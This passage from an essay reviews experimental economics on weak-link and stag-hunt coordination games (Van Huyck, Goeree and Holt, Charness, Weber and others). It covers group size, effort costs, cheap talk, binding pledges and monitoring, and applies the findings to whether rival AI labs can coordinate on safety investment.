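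The players understood the game. When Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round. When the cost returned, the same people lowered their effort again, and 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. Their record of near-perfect effort had not reassured them, presumably because everyone knew it had cost nothing. A lab's good record from a period when safety required little sacrifice may be similarly weak evidence of what it will do when a release is at stake.

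Van Huyck and colleagues then moved some of these players into pairs (and in one case a group of three) with the original payoffs. Among players who met a new partner every round, 37% chose 7 in the first round, even though most had just seen coordination collapse in a large group. Their choices showed no clear trend after that. Among players who kept the same partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds.

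Keeping the same partner makes it worthwhile to lead. A player who chooses 7 while the partner chooses 1 loses 60 cents that round and recovers it the first time both choose 7. Leading still takes patience, because the experimenters told each pair only the lower of its two efforts. A partner who chose 1 could discover the other's higher effort only by choosing a higher effort too. In a group of 15, a leader who chose 7 would lose 60 cents a round as long as any of the other 14 chose 1.

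### Why larger groups do worse

In the 1990 game, choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others also choose 7 and 10 cents if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 1 pays 70 cents for certain. For a player who expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, 7 is the better choice only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will choose it. If the others choose independently, the player has to be 50% sure that a single partner will choose 7, 84% sure of each of four others, or 95% sure of each of 14. The payoffs and the trustworthiness of any one person are the same in all three cases, but a larger group has more people who might choose 1.

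Repeating the game can then lower effort round after round. Suppose everybody aims for the last round's minimum, but each player has a one-in-four chance of choosing one step below it. The minimum then has a 44% chance of falling in a pair, 76% in a group of five and 99% in a group of 15. A player who chooses a step too high does nothing to offset this. In Crawford's 1997 model, players' differing guesses about each other make their choices drift. The drift's direction and strength depend on group size and on whether payoffs depend on the minimum, and it affects where the group ends up even after the players have learned to predict each other.

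Tying payoffs to the lowest effort matters as much here as the number of players. In a second set of experiments, published in 1991, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tied payoffs to the median effort in groups of nine. Effort did not decline in those groups, and nearly all of them settled at the median of their own first round. The comparison is imperfect because the second game also penalized mismatched efforts more heavily, as Devetag and Ortmann point out in *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments. They also describe a cleaner test, in which Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2001) varied both the group size (five or seven) and whether payoffs depended on the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest effort. First-round choices responded more to which effort determined payoffs than to group size.

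This makes sense if people worry about a single low choice. If each of four others is 90% likely to choose high, the chance that all four do is 66%, but the chance that at least three do is 95%. A group that can tolerate one low choice is therefore in a much better position than a group of the same size that can't.

### How cheap effort has to be

A simple rule combines group size with the cost of effort. Let *a* be each player's gain when the group's minimum rises by one step, and let *b* be a player's cost of raising their own effort by one step. If *n* players at the same effort move up a step one after another, everyone but the last loses *b*, because the minimum doesn't rise until the last player moves. The last player gains *a* − *b*, so the changes add up to *a* − *nb*. If they move back down one after another, the first player to move loses *a* − *b*, and each of the others then gains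 *b* by following.

Suppose players usually move toward higher payoffs but sometimes make mistakes. Their effort will then tend to drift upward if the number of players is below *a*/*b* and downward if it is above.

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, derive this rule from a potential function, a quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes effort. In the weak-link game, the potential is *a* times the lowest effort minus *b* times the sum of all efforts. If everyone chooses the same effort *e*, the potential equals (*a* − *nb*)*e*, so it is largest at the highest effort when *n* is below *a*/*b* and at the lowest effort when *n* is above *a*/*b*. With two players, the rule selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

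The next table applies the rule to the 1990 game's 20-cent benefit. The middle column uses the game's cost of 10 cents a step, and the last column gives the cost below which noisy play would favor high effort.

| Players | *a* − *nb* | Cost per step must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 cents |
| 5 | −30 cents | 4 cents |
| 15 | −$1.30 | 1.3 cents |

Pairs were exactly at the tipping point, which fits the lack of a trend among players who kept changing partners. The large groups were far beyond it, although each step that all 15 members took together would have earned the group $1.50 after costs. The rule underestimates how well pairs that stayed together did, because it assumes that players ignore how their own choice affects what their partner does next.

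To test the rule, Goeree and Holt changed the cost of effort without changing the equilibria. Students at the University of Virginia chose any effort from 110 to 170 and met a new partner in each of ten rounds. Each earned the lower of the pair's two efforts in cents, minus a fraction of their own effort. Any common effort is an equilibrium as long as that fraction is below 1, so the equilibria alone don't predict different behavior at one quarter and three quarters. Effort started at about 140 in both versions. In the last three rounds, it averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost.

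Groups of three behaved similarly. At a cost of one tenth, effort rose to the maximum and stayed there, and at a cost of one half it fell to near the model's prediction of 129. The next table combines these results with those from 1990, leaving out the pairs that stayed together. The rule predicts that effort will rise if the third column is below 1 and fall if it is above 1.

| Players in a group | Cost as a share of benefit | Players × cost share | What happened to effort |
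|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 0 | 0 | 96% reached the maximum |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Rose to the maximum |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Rose to 159 out of 170 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No clear trend |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Fell to 126 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Fell to near 129 |
| 14–16 | 0.5 | 7–8 | 72% reached the minimum |

The predicted direction is right in every row. The exact level is harder to predict, since averages in the three high-cost sessions with pairs ended at 112, 131 and 135. The evidence on groups of three is also limited to one session of 12 people at each cost. But it fits earlier work by Knez and Camerer (1994), who used a cost share of one half and found that coordination worsened most when groups grew from two players to three. According to Goeree and Holt, their explanation was that two players have to worry only about each other, while a third makes everyone consider what the other two believe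 about each other.

### Risk and reward in stag hunts

The belief threshold in a two-player stag hunt plays the same role as the *a*/*b* rule in larger groups. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) varied this threshold directly in an experiment that Devetag and Ortmann call perhaps the most intriguing in the field. Hunting the stag together paid 1, hunting it alone paid 0, and hunting rabbits paid *x* whatever the other player did, so the belief threshold was *x*. People in groups of eight played 75 rounds, each with a new *x* drawn at random between 0 and 1.

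In the first ten rounds, players hunted the stag 85% of the time when *x* was below 0.5 and 65% of the time when it was above. In the last ten rounds, the figures were almost 100% and about 90%. The threshold mattered much less once players had learned to expect each other to hunt the stag.

Players did far worse when Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) kept *x* at 0.8 throughout, the same threshold as in the first stag hunt between two labs. Those who could not communicate mostly failed to coordinate on the stag. Devetag and Ortmann suggest that the constantly changing payoffs in the other experiment stopped people from repeating what had happened before and made them look for a general principle. About half of that experiment's rounds were also easy, in that hunting the stag was risk-dominant as well as efficient.

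Easy rounds seem to have helped groups coordinate in hard ones in this experiment, but five rounds of free effort didn't help the large groups in the 1990 experiment. It isn't clear why, because the groups differed in size and this experiment alternated easy and hard rounds, while the 1990 one ran them in separate blocks. Starting with cheap precautions may or may not help rival labs cooperate on harder ones.

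Whether players expect to meet again affects their choices from the start. In a stag hunt experiment by Clark and Sefton (2001), 60% of the players who would keep the same partner took the risky action in the first round, compared with 30% of those who would change partners. The players had no shared history yet, so the difference must have come from looking ahead. A player with a lasting partner can accept a loss in one round to show good intentions.

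### The dispute over how common failure is

In a 2003 textbook, the economist Colin Camerer listed frequent coordination failure as one of the basic conclusions of this research. Devetag and Ortmann, by contrast, conclude that failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", both in experiments and outside them.

They don't dispute the 1990 result. Several other teams repeated it with the same payoffs and groups of six to 14, and others found the same slide with slightly different payoffs. Their argument is that many small changes prevent it. Effort is higher when:

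- it costs less, or the safe choice pays less
- the group is smaller, or payoffs depend on something more forgiving than the minimum
- the same people keep playing together
- players have more rounds, with less at stake in each, or a finer scale of effort to experiment with
- everyone in a small group can see everyone's choices

Communication, gradual growth from a small group and bonuses for high effort also help. Devetag and Ortmann argue that most of these changes make an experiment more like the real world, where people talk, meet repeatedly and adjust in small steps, and that the original design was therefore an unusually hard test.

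That is a good argument against treating collapse as inevitable, but it doesn't show how often coordination fails outside experiments. Experimenters choose which designs to try, so the share of designs that succeed doesn't measure how often coordination succeeds in the world. Devetag and Ortmann concede that researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether the payoffs in their experiments resemble real ones, and that a review like theirs can hardly settle how widespread coordination failure is.

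Their list also applies unevenly to AI labs. The frontier labs are few, they face each other repeatedly, and each can raise its safety investment gradually. But slowing down is expensive, and rivals can't see most of each other's precautions.

Players can also escape the bad equilibrium by choosing their partners. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) let players decide whom to interact with, and groups of every size they tried reached the efficient equilibrium. High performers excluded low performers early on, and the low performers then raised their effort. Labs could similarly exclude a careless lab from a joint testing program or a shared supply of safety research, but this wouldn't protect anyone from a catastrophe caused by that lab's models.

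### Teams and larger stakes

A frontier lab is an organization, and groups of people may play these games differently from individuals. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2008), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, had 825 participants play six coordination games, each for 20 rounds among the same five players. In some games all five players were individuals, and in others all five were teams of three who discussed the choice in an online chat and had to agree on a number. Every team member received the full payoff, so individual incentives were the same in both cases.

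Teams earned about 20% more per person than individuals across the six games. Feri and colleagues (2010) report the same advantage in the published version, which has 1,101 participants. In a statistical model of learning, teams gave more weight to what they would have earned from choices they had not made, which drew them toward the more profitable equilibria.

Only two of the six games were weak-link games, however. One used the 1990 payoffs, and in the other any effort above 1 could leave a player with nothing. Teams chose higher efforts than individuals in both games, but effort tended to fall over time for teams as well as individuals. In a weak-link experiment with five two-person teams, Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and So (2015) found that teams did at least as well as individuals when the groups stayed the same, but widely failed to coordinate when the experimenters reshuffled the groups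 every round. Rival labs are closer to the groups that stayed the same.

The members of these teams also wanted the same thing. A lab's safety staff, product managers and investors often want different things, so a discussion among them may favor the efficient equilibrium less reliably.

The stakes are a more obvious difference. In the 1990 experiment, a player could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, while a frontier lab's decision can involve billions of dollars. Larger stakes needn't lead to more effort, because multiplying every payoff by a million leaves *a*/*b* unchanged. In Goeree and Holt's model, higher stakes make costly mistakes rarer, so play moves closer to whichever extreme the rule favors. If there are too many players for the cost of effort, higher stakes would lower effort. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) provide some experimental support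 for part of this, finding that stag hunt players settled down faster when a wrong choice cost them more.

A change in the relative stakes can help, such as a larger gain from mutual effort (*a*) with the cost (*b*) held constant. A lab that comes to think a disaster would be worse than it had assumed has a higher *a* and the same *b*.

### Whether AI safety depends on the weakest lab

In a pure weak-link game, a careful player's effort is wasted if even one other player is careless. AI safety rarely works quite like that. If two labs each risk a separate accident, a lab that prevents its own still makes everyone safer.

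Suppose a careless lab has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. In the weak-link version, the risk is 40% whether one lab is careless or all of them are. In the other version, each careless lab adds an independent 40% chance, so two careless labs make the total risk 64%. (The first stag hunt between two labs, with risks of 40% and 60%, was close to this.) The table shows how much one lab's precautions reduce the risk of disaster, in percentage points.

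| Other labs that are careless | Weak link | Independent accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 |

In both versions a lab's precautions reduce risk most when its rivals are careful, which makes this a coordination game, but the effect of group size is very different. If a lab thinks each rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, then with one rival its precautions reduce the risk by an average of 20 points in the weak-link version and 32 points in the other. With four rivals, the figures are 2.5 and about 16. Adding three labs therefore cuts the incentive by almost nine tenths in the weak-link version and by about half in the other. The weak-link experiments probably exaggerate the effect of group size on labs whose main danger is separate accidents.

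The type of game also depends on the danger. Misuse is close to a weak-link game, because someone who wants help with a weapon can try every available model and needs only one that complies. Strict safeguards at four labs therefore achieve little if a fifth lab has a comparably capable model without them. The players include every lab whose models are good enough to do harm, even labs well behind the frontier.

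For dangers that come from new capabilities, the leading lab matters most, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. A lab with a clear lead can lower the risk by itself while its lead lasts. Once several labs are level, the least restrained of them sets the frontier, so restraint becomes a weak-link game. The players are then the labs at or near the frontier, and their number can change as labs catch up or drop out.

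Safety research is different again because, if labs publish what they learn, each lab's spending adds to a shared stock of knowledge, and one lab's breakthrough can be enough for everybody. Each lab may then prefer to let the others pay. More trust between rivals doesn't solve this free-rider problem, since a lab that is sure the others will do the research has even less reason to do its own.

### A handful of labs

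Where the weak-link form does fit, having few labs helps, but perhaps not enough. By the *a*/*b* rule, three labs need each step of safety to be worth more than three times its cost to each of them, and five labs need it to be worth more than five times its cost. Only the lab's own benefit counts, so a precaution worth a hundred times its cost to the public can still fail the test if a lab captures only twice the cost.

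The experiments suggest that coordination is much harder for a handful of players than for two. Pairs that stay together usually reach the efficient equilibrium. Adding a third player makes coordination much harder, effort tended to decline even in stable groups of five teams, and coordination has collapsed in groups of six as it has in groups of 15. The success of stable pairs is therefore weak evidence that three to five labs could coordinate, although most of these games set a high cost of effort, at half the benefit.

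The weak-link game also leaves out the prize for winning that made cooperation harder or impossible in the winner-take-all version of the two-lab example. In the 1990 game, a player who undercuts the group earns less than one who goes along with it. The large groups that Van Huyck and colleagues studied therefore failed to coordinate even though their players had no temptation to cheat, so labs that are tempted to cheat need something those groups lacked. One obvious candidate is the chance to talk before choosing.

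## Experiments on communication and binding promises

Players who can talk before choosing can try to escape a bad equilibrium by promising each other to aim for the good one. Economists call such promises cheap talk if they bind nobody and making them doesn't directly change anyone's payoff. A lab's blog post about its safety plans is close to cheap talk. In theory, cheap talk may change nothing, because there is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. In experiments, it often helps a great deal, but less reliably when a player can profit from a false promise.

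### One promise or two

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, also ran their stag hunt in versions that allowed messages. Players met a series of partners. Playing safe earned 800 points whatever the partner did, while cooperating earned 1,000 points if both players did it and nothing if only one did, so the belief threshold was 0.8. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reports that in the last 11 of the 22 rounds, players who could not communicate never both cooperated. Both cooperated in 53% of pairs when one player could announce a choice beforehand, and in 90% when both could.

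When only one player sends a message, the receiver is reassured, but the sender still has to guess whether the receiver believes it. In the first 11 rounds, receivers cooperated 82% of the time after a promise to cooperate, which gave senders barely enough reason to keep their promises. Most of the sender's doubt goes away when the receiver also makes a promise.

Messages from both sides can also conflict. Suppose two labs want a common testing standard, but each prefers the one it already uses. If only one lab makes a proposal, the other can adopt it, but if both propose their own standard at the same time, they are no closer to agreement. In another type of game Cooper and colleagues tested, one-way messages increased efficient play, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

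### Aumann's objection

In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate carries no information in some coordination games. In his example, each player earns the following:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 9 | 0 |
| **Player plays safe** | 8 | 7 |

In Aumann's game, mutual cooperation is the efficient equilibrium, but a player does better by cooperating only if they believe the probability that their partner will cooperate is above 0.875. A player who plans to play safe earns 8 if the partner cooperates and 7 otherwise, so they benefit from promising to cooperate if the partner believes them. Honest and dishonest players would therefore make the same promise. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". His objection doesn't apply to the game that Cooper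 and colleagues used, because a safe player there earned 800 points whatever the partner did and had nothing to gain from lying.

In the first stag hunt between the two labs, a lab that cuts safety expects a payoff of 48 if its rival invests and only 20 if its rival cuts too. It therefore benefits when its rival invests. Real labs are probably in a similar position, so a lab that plans to race might sign a pledge just to encourage the others to be careful.

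The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would work anyway. A promise in his game is self-committing, meaning that a player who expects to be believed does best by keeping it (earning 9 rather than 8). It is not self-signaling, because the sender wants to be believed whether or not the promise is true. Farrell also thought that timing mattered. Players who promise before deciding may talk themselves into cooperating, but Aumann's argument is compelling for players who decide first. By that reasoning, a pledge is less credible if the lab had already fixed its release schedule when it signed.

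### Two tests that disagree

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared the two payoff structures directly. Students at the University of Manchester played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and in half of the sessions both players first announced a choice by computer. These messages raised the share of pairs that reached the efficient equilibrium from 2% to 70% with Cooper's payoffs, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% with payoffs like Aumann's.

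Players promised to cooperate more than 80% of the time in both games. When both players had promised, both cooperated 93% of the time in the game with Cooper's payoffs but only 25% of the time in the game with Aumann's.

In the Aumann game, messages also made it more common for one player to cooperate while the other did not, from 27% of pairs without messages to 47% with them. Those frequencies imply that players averaged about 638 points a round with messages and 649 without, so the extra cooperation did not raise average earnings. With Cooper's payoffs, messages raised average earnings from about 684 points to 886.

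Charness got much better results in games to which Aumann's objection also applies. At Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, one player in each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, which the experimenter passed to the other player. Pairs reached the efficient equilibrium 86% of the time, compared with 16% without messages, and senders kept 94% of their promises to cooperate.

Charness then tested Farrell's point about timing by making senders record their choice before writing the message. The share of efficient outcomes fell to 38%, and only 57% of the senders who promised to cooperate had recorded that choice. Of the six groups in this version, two nearly always cooperated, two quickly stopped cooperating almost entirely, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

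In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised did so. The next table gives the share of pairs that reached mutual cooperation in each experiment.

| Experiment | Payoffs | Who sent messages | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | A lie gains nothing | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | A lie gains nothing | Both players | 0% | 90% |
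| Clark and colleagues | A lie gains nothing | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | A lie can pay | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | A lie can pay | One player | 16% | 86% |
| Charness | Prisoner's dilemma | One player | – | 2% |

These results mostly match players' incentives to make honest promises and keep them. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise isn't self-committing, because a player whose partner believes it does better by breaking it. With Cooper's payoffs, a player does best to keep a believed promise and gains nothing from a false one. With Aumann's payoffs, a player also does best to keep a believed promise but can gain from a false one. Talk in that game worked very well in Barcelona but hardly at all in Manchester.

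Payoffs can't explain that difference, because Charness also tried Clark and colleagues' exact payoffs in Barcelona and found that 84% of pairs reached the efficient equilibrium. The Manchester players sent two messages by computer rather than one on paper, and the students may also have had different expectations. Charness draws no firm conclusion about the cause.

However, both groups were responding sensibly to the people around them. In Barcelona, partners usually believed promises, so keeping them was profitable. In Manchester, players broke promises so often that the most profitable plan was to promise cooperation and then choose the safe action. Honoring promises is therefore partly a coordination problem itself, with a good and a bad equilibrium. If the labs are in an Aumann game, the payoffs alone won't determine whether they believe each other.

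Honest communication isn't always enough either. Clark and colleagues designed a third game in which a player who meant to play safe earned more if the partner did too, so nobody had a reason to lie. Only about half of the announcements were promises to cooperate, and players mostly used the messages to agree to play safe. They earned 900 points when both played safe and 1,000 when both cooperated, so they had little to gain from the risk of cooperating. Labs that consider a race almost as good as mutual restraint might likewise use honest talks to confirm that they will all race.

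A formal oath can make nonbinding communication more effective. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, each player voluntarily signed an oath to tell the truth before entering the lab. Coordination rose by nearly 50%, senders' messages became more truthful, and receivers trusted them more. Breaking the oath carried no penalty, so a signature may have some effect even when nobody can enforce it. But the players signed only for themselves. A chief executive who signs for a company may feel less bound by the oath, and a successor may not feel bound at all.

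### Promises in groups

A promise reliable enough for a pair may not be reliable enough for a group. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, had groups of nine play a weak-link game with the 1990 payoffs. Before each of the eight rounds, every player could send a number from 1 to 7 to indicate planned effort, and everyone saw how many players had sent each number.

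In the first round, 86% of those who announced 7 then chose it. If the eight other members of a group each keep that promise 86% of the time, independently, the chance that all of them do is about 30%. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 50%, assuming anyone who breaks the promise chooses 1.

Messages still helped, with most players choosing 7 by the end in six of the eight sessions that allowed them and in none of the four that didn't. The benefit emerged over repeated rounds, since about 80% of players chose 7 in the first round whether or not they could communicate. When they couldn't, a few low choices led the others to choose lower numbers too. Messages let players signal after a bad round that they still meant to aim high.

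That measure of success is generous for a weak-link game, where a majority isn't enough. Earnings are a better measure of how much the messages achieved. A player could earn at most $10.40 over the eight rounds. Without messages, session averages ranged from $4.23 to $4.90. With messages, six sessions averaged more than $7, but only one of them reached the maximum. Another session averaged $3.90, less than any session without messages. In the two sessions that failed, many players announced 7 and chose a lower number, while others announced 1 and chose it.

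Free conversation can help players cooperate more than a message containing a single number, at least when the incentives are right. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a repeated game in which four players almost never cooperated without communication. When they could chat before each repeated game and the next round counted for three quarters as much as the present one, cooperation became almost complete. When the next round counted for only half as much, cooperation was barely an equilibrium, and players struggled to coordinate even with chat.

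It also matters whether everyone knows that everyone else has heard the message. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) had groups of eight play ten rounds of a weak-link game with the 1990 payoffs. Each player then wrote advice for a successor in the next group and, as an incentive to give good advice, received a payment equal to the successor's earnings. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* that the advice led later groups to the efficient equilibrium only when every member received all of it and someone read it aloud to the whole group.

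Reading the message aloud lets each listener know that the others have heard the same words and know that everyone else has, though it adds no information about the game. Suppose instead that a player has a written message and is 90% sure that each of the seven others has read it and taken it seriously. The chance that all seven have is only 48%, again below 50%.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit tested a simpler message, an instruction from the experimenter to choose the highest effort. It overcame coordination failure in groups that stayed together, but only if someone also read it aloud. It failed when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after each round, even when everyone had heard it, so a common message seems to work only if the group also stays together.

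### Promises that become binding

Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, combine communication with commitment in a weak-link game. Players post an intended effort and can revise it before a deadline, though they may not get another chance to do so. At the deadline, the latest posted effort becomes the actual choice. An announcement is therefore almost as nonbinding as cheap talk at first, but becomes harder to take back as the deadline approaches.

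An example with two players and the 1990 payoffs shows why this helps. Both have posted an effort of 1, which would earn them 70 cents each, and one gets a chance to revise. If that player moves to 7 and the partner later gets a chance to follow, both earn $1.30. If the partner never gets that chance, the player who moved earns only 10 cents. The move risks 60 cents to gain 60 cents, so it is worthwhile if the partner has at least a 50% chance of another revision. Early on, another revision is nearly certain. The partner has good reason to follow, because the first player has already posted 7 and has no reason to lower it once both have posted 7.

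A larger group needs more time. With six players, whoever moves first needs all five others to get another opportunity to move, so each must have about an 87% chance of getting one. But given enough time, those chances also approach certainty. Avoyan and Ramos show that, in theory, only the efficient outcome remains. Cheap talk never has this effect because players can ignore it and make a fresh choice afterwards.

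In the experiment, incremental commitment significantly increased players' earnings and led to more efficient outcomes than several nonbinding forms of communication. This advantage depends on someone enforcing the deadline and holding each player to the last posted choice, and nobody does this for labs that sign a voluntary pledge.

### Watching others choose

Labs might need fewer promises if they could see what the others were doing. Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, gave groups of six students 60 seconds in each of ten rounds to adjust their effort between 1 and 7. Only their effort at the end of the minute affected earnings. In some groups, players could watch everyone else. In others, they could watch only their two neighbors in a virtual circle, and in the rest they could watch no one. All groups learned everyone's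 final choice after each round.

| What players could watch | Groups that reached the efficient equilibrium | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 of 10 | 45% |
| Two neighbors | 4 of 10 | 53% |
| All five others | 8 of 10 | 71% |

When players could see everyone's effort, they could raise their own first without losing much if others didn't follow. In one group, five players raised their effort to 7 within 11 seconds of the start, but the sixth stayed at 1. Many of the five then lowered theirs before the minute ended and lost little. They tried again in the next two rounds, and the sixth player joined them in the fourth. The group stayed at the efficient equilibrium for the rest of the experiment.

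Seeing only two neighbors did not reliably help, even though each player's choices could in principle pass information around the circle. A neighbor at 7 might be responding to high effort further along or trying to encourage someone who was still at 1. In one round, a whole group had reached 7 when one player dropped out with three seconds left. The neighbors reacted, then their neighbors did, and by the end of the round four of the six had fallen to 1. Such panics mostly disappeared in later rounds when all players could see each other, but continued among players who saw only their neighbors.

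Groups with full visibility were still vulnerable to last-second changes. Two of these groups failed, each apparently because one player lowered effort just before time ran out. Under Avoyan and Ramos's rules, a player could not count on being able to do that.

### What makes a signed pledge credible

A pledge that the labs sign together in public has two advantages over separate private assurances. Each lab knows that the others have seen the same text, and each gets a promise in return for its own. Much of this benefit can be lost if one lab doesn't sign. In Clark and colleagues' version of Cooper's game, when only one player promised to cooperate, that player cooperated 28% of the time, not much more than the 17% among players who could not communicate.

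The pledge also needs to be specific. Messages in most of these experiments named an exact action, so partners could tell whether a sender had kept a promise. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that a vague commitment to responsible development would work. Clark and colleagues suspected, but didn't test, that "I intend to choose" would influence a partner more than "I want you to choose". A lab's statement that the whole industry should slow down is more like "I want you to choose", because a lab that planned to race could make it just as easily.

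A modest penalty for breaking a pledge can help a lot if the labs are in a stag hunt, but very little if they are not. Suppose a lab that breaks its pledge loses *F*, perhaps through a forfeited deposit. In the first stag hunt between the two labs, investing in safety is the best choice if *p* is at least (8 − *F*)/10. A penalty of 3 lowers the belief threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, and a penalty of 8 removes the need for trust. In the original dilemma between the labs, any penalty below 14 leaves each lab better off cutting safety when its rival invests.

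A freely revisable pledge makes it easier for a lab to go first, but it also lets a lab back out at the worst moment. One compromise is a pledge that stays revisable until all the necessary labs have signed, then binds them all. A lab that signed early would lose nothing if the others refused. If somebody could enforce it, such a pledge would work even in the dilemma, where each lab would get 50 with the pledge and 20 without it.

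Finally, other labs must be able to see whether a signer complies. An evaluator who reports to all of them at once would come closer to the setting in which eight of ten groups succeeded, while private exchanges between pairs of labs would be closer to the circle. But the students could see each other's exact effort within seconds, which no evaluator can offer. The longer a breach stays hidden, the more the labs would have to rely on penalties.

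## Growing a coordinated group from a pair

Pairs that keep playing together usually settle on high effort, while groups that start large usually fall to low effort. A group that must end up large might therefore do better to start as a pair and add members later. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) tested this idea with a weak-link game in which every payoff was 40 cents lower than in the 1990 experiment. Each player earned 90 cents a round if everyone chose an effort of 7 and 30 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents.

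### From two players to twelve

Each growth session had 12 students and lasted 22 rounds. Two students played alone for the first five or six rounds, while the other ten waited and earned a fixed payment. The ten then joined one at a time, except that in one of Weber's three schedules the last two joined together. The fourth student joined after eight or nine rounds, and all 12 played together for the last four or five. Everyone knew the schedule from the start.

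In nine sessions, the waiting students sat in the same room and saw the lowest effort after each round, and the players knew this. In three other sessions, the waiting students sat in another room and joined without knowing what had happened. Weber also ran five control sessions in which all 12 students played from the beginning.

The minimum effort fell to 1 in all five control groups and was never above 4. Among the nine groups whose entrants knew the record, three kept a minimum of 7 as they grew to 12 members. Three more reached 12 members with a minimum of 3, 4 or 5, although one soon fell to 1. The remaining three were already at 1 when the last member joined. All three groups with uninformed entrants were at 1 by the time they had eight members.

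The table shows the average minimum effort as the groups grew.

| Groups | 2 members | 3 | 4–6 | 7–11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed entrants, stayed at 7 while growing (3 groups) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Informed entrants, reached full size at 3 to 5 (3 groups) | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Informed entrants, reached full size at 1 (3 groups) | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
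| Uninformed entrants (3 groups) | 6.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Full success in one group out of three is a big improvement on none, but the sample is small. If each session counts as one observation, the difference between the informed groups and the controls is significant only at the 10% level, in a one-tailed test.

Only a handful of frontier labs exist, so the middle columns are more relevant to them than the last one. Five of the nine informed groups had a minimum of 7 with three members, and all five still had it with six. By contrast, Weber reports an earlier experiment in which ten groups began with six players, and none had a minimum above 3 in the fifth round.

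*Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000) reports an even clearer result with groups of three. Four pairs each added a third player who knew their record, and all four groups chose 7 in every round after that. Only one of seven groups that began with three players reached the efficient equilibrium.

### Why growth works

As in the 1990 game, a player who chooses 7 needs at least a 50% chance that everyone else will too. In a group that starts with 12 strangers, each player has to be about 94% sure that each of the other 11 will choose 7. Suppose 11 players have been choosing 7 for several rounds, and each is 99% sure that each of the others will do so again. When a twelfth player joins, each incumbent needs to be only about 55% sure that the newcomer will choose 7. The newcomer, who has seen the record, can be about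 90% sure that all 11 incumbents will choose 7 again.

Growing a group from a pair works only if the newcomer knows the group's record and the incumbents know that the newcomer knows it. In each of the three uninformed groups, at least six of the ten entrants chose less than 7 on their first turn. An incumbent who expects this does better by lowering effort before the newcomer has done anything, so a perfect record among the incumbents doesn't protect the group.

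Weber's explanation is a simple model of learning. A player's next choice lies between that player's last choice and the group's last minimum, plus a random error that shrinks as the group gains experience. An informed entrant adjusts in the same way, so someone who would have chosen 5 with no information might choose 6 after seeing a run of 7s. An uninformed entrant does not adjust, and also increases everyone's error because nobody is sure what will happen next. The model predicts that a group that adds only informed entrants will tend to do better than a group that starts at full size, and that slower growth will work better than faster growth.

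It also shows why growth remains risky, since an entrant who moves from 5 to 6 still pulls down a group that was at 7. The minimum fell 34 times in the growth sessions. In 24 of those cases a new member had just arrived, and only one fall came during a pause in growth. Players can learn to expect these falls. One group got used to dropping a step whenever it grew, and several members began to lower their effort in advance. A coalition of labs could develop a similar habit if it weakened its standard each time to get another lab to sign.

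People who control a group's growth also tend to rush it. In a related experiment, Weber let a "manager" decide when to add members, and all four managers initially added them too fast. Two started over, grew their groups more slowly, and reached 12 members with a minimum of 6 or 7. Weber suggests that expanding a group once it meets certain conditions may work better than following a fixed timetable.

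### How firmly a precedent holds

A core group is useful only if its good record lasts. The strongest evidence that records last comes from the median-effort game, where groups generally stayed at the median of their first round. *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991) attributed each group's equilibrium to the "historical accident" of that first median.

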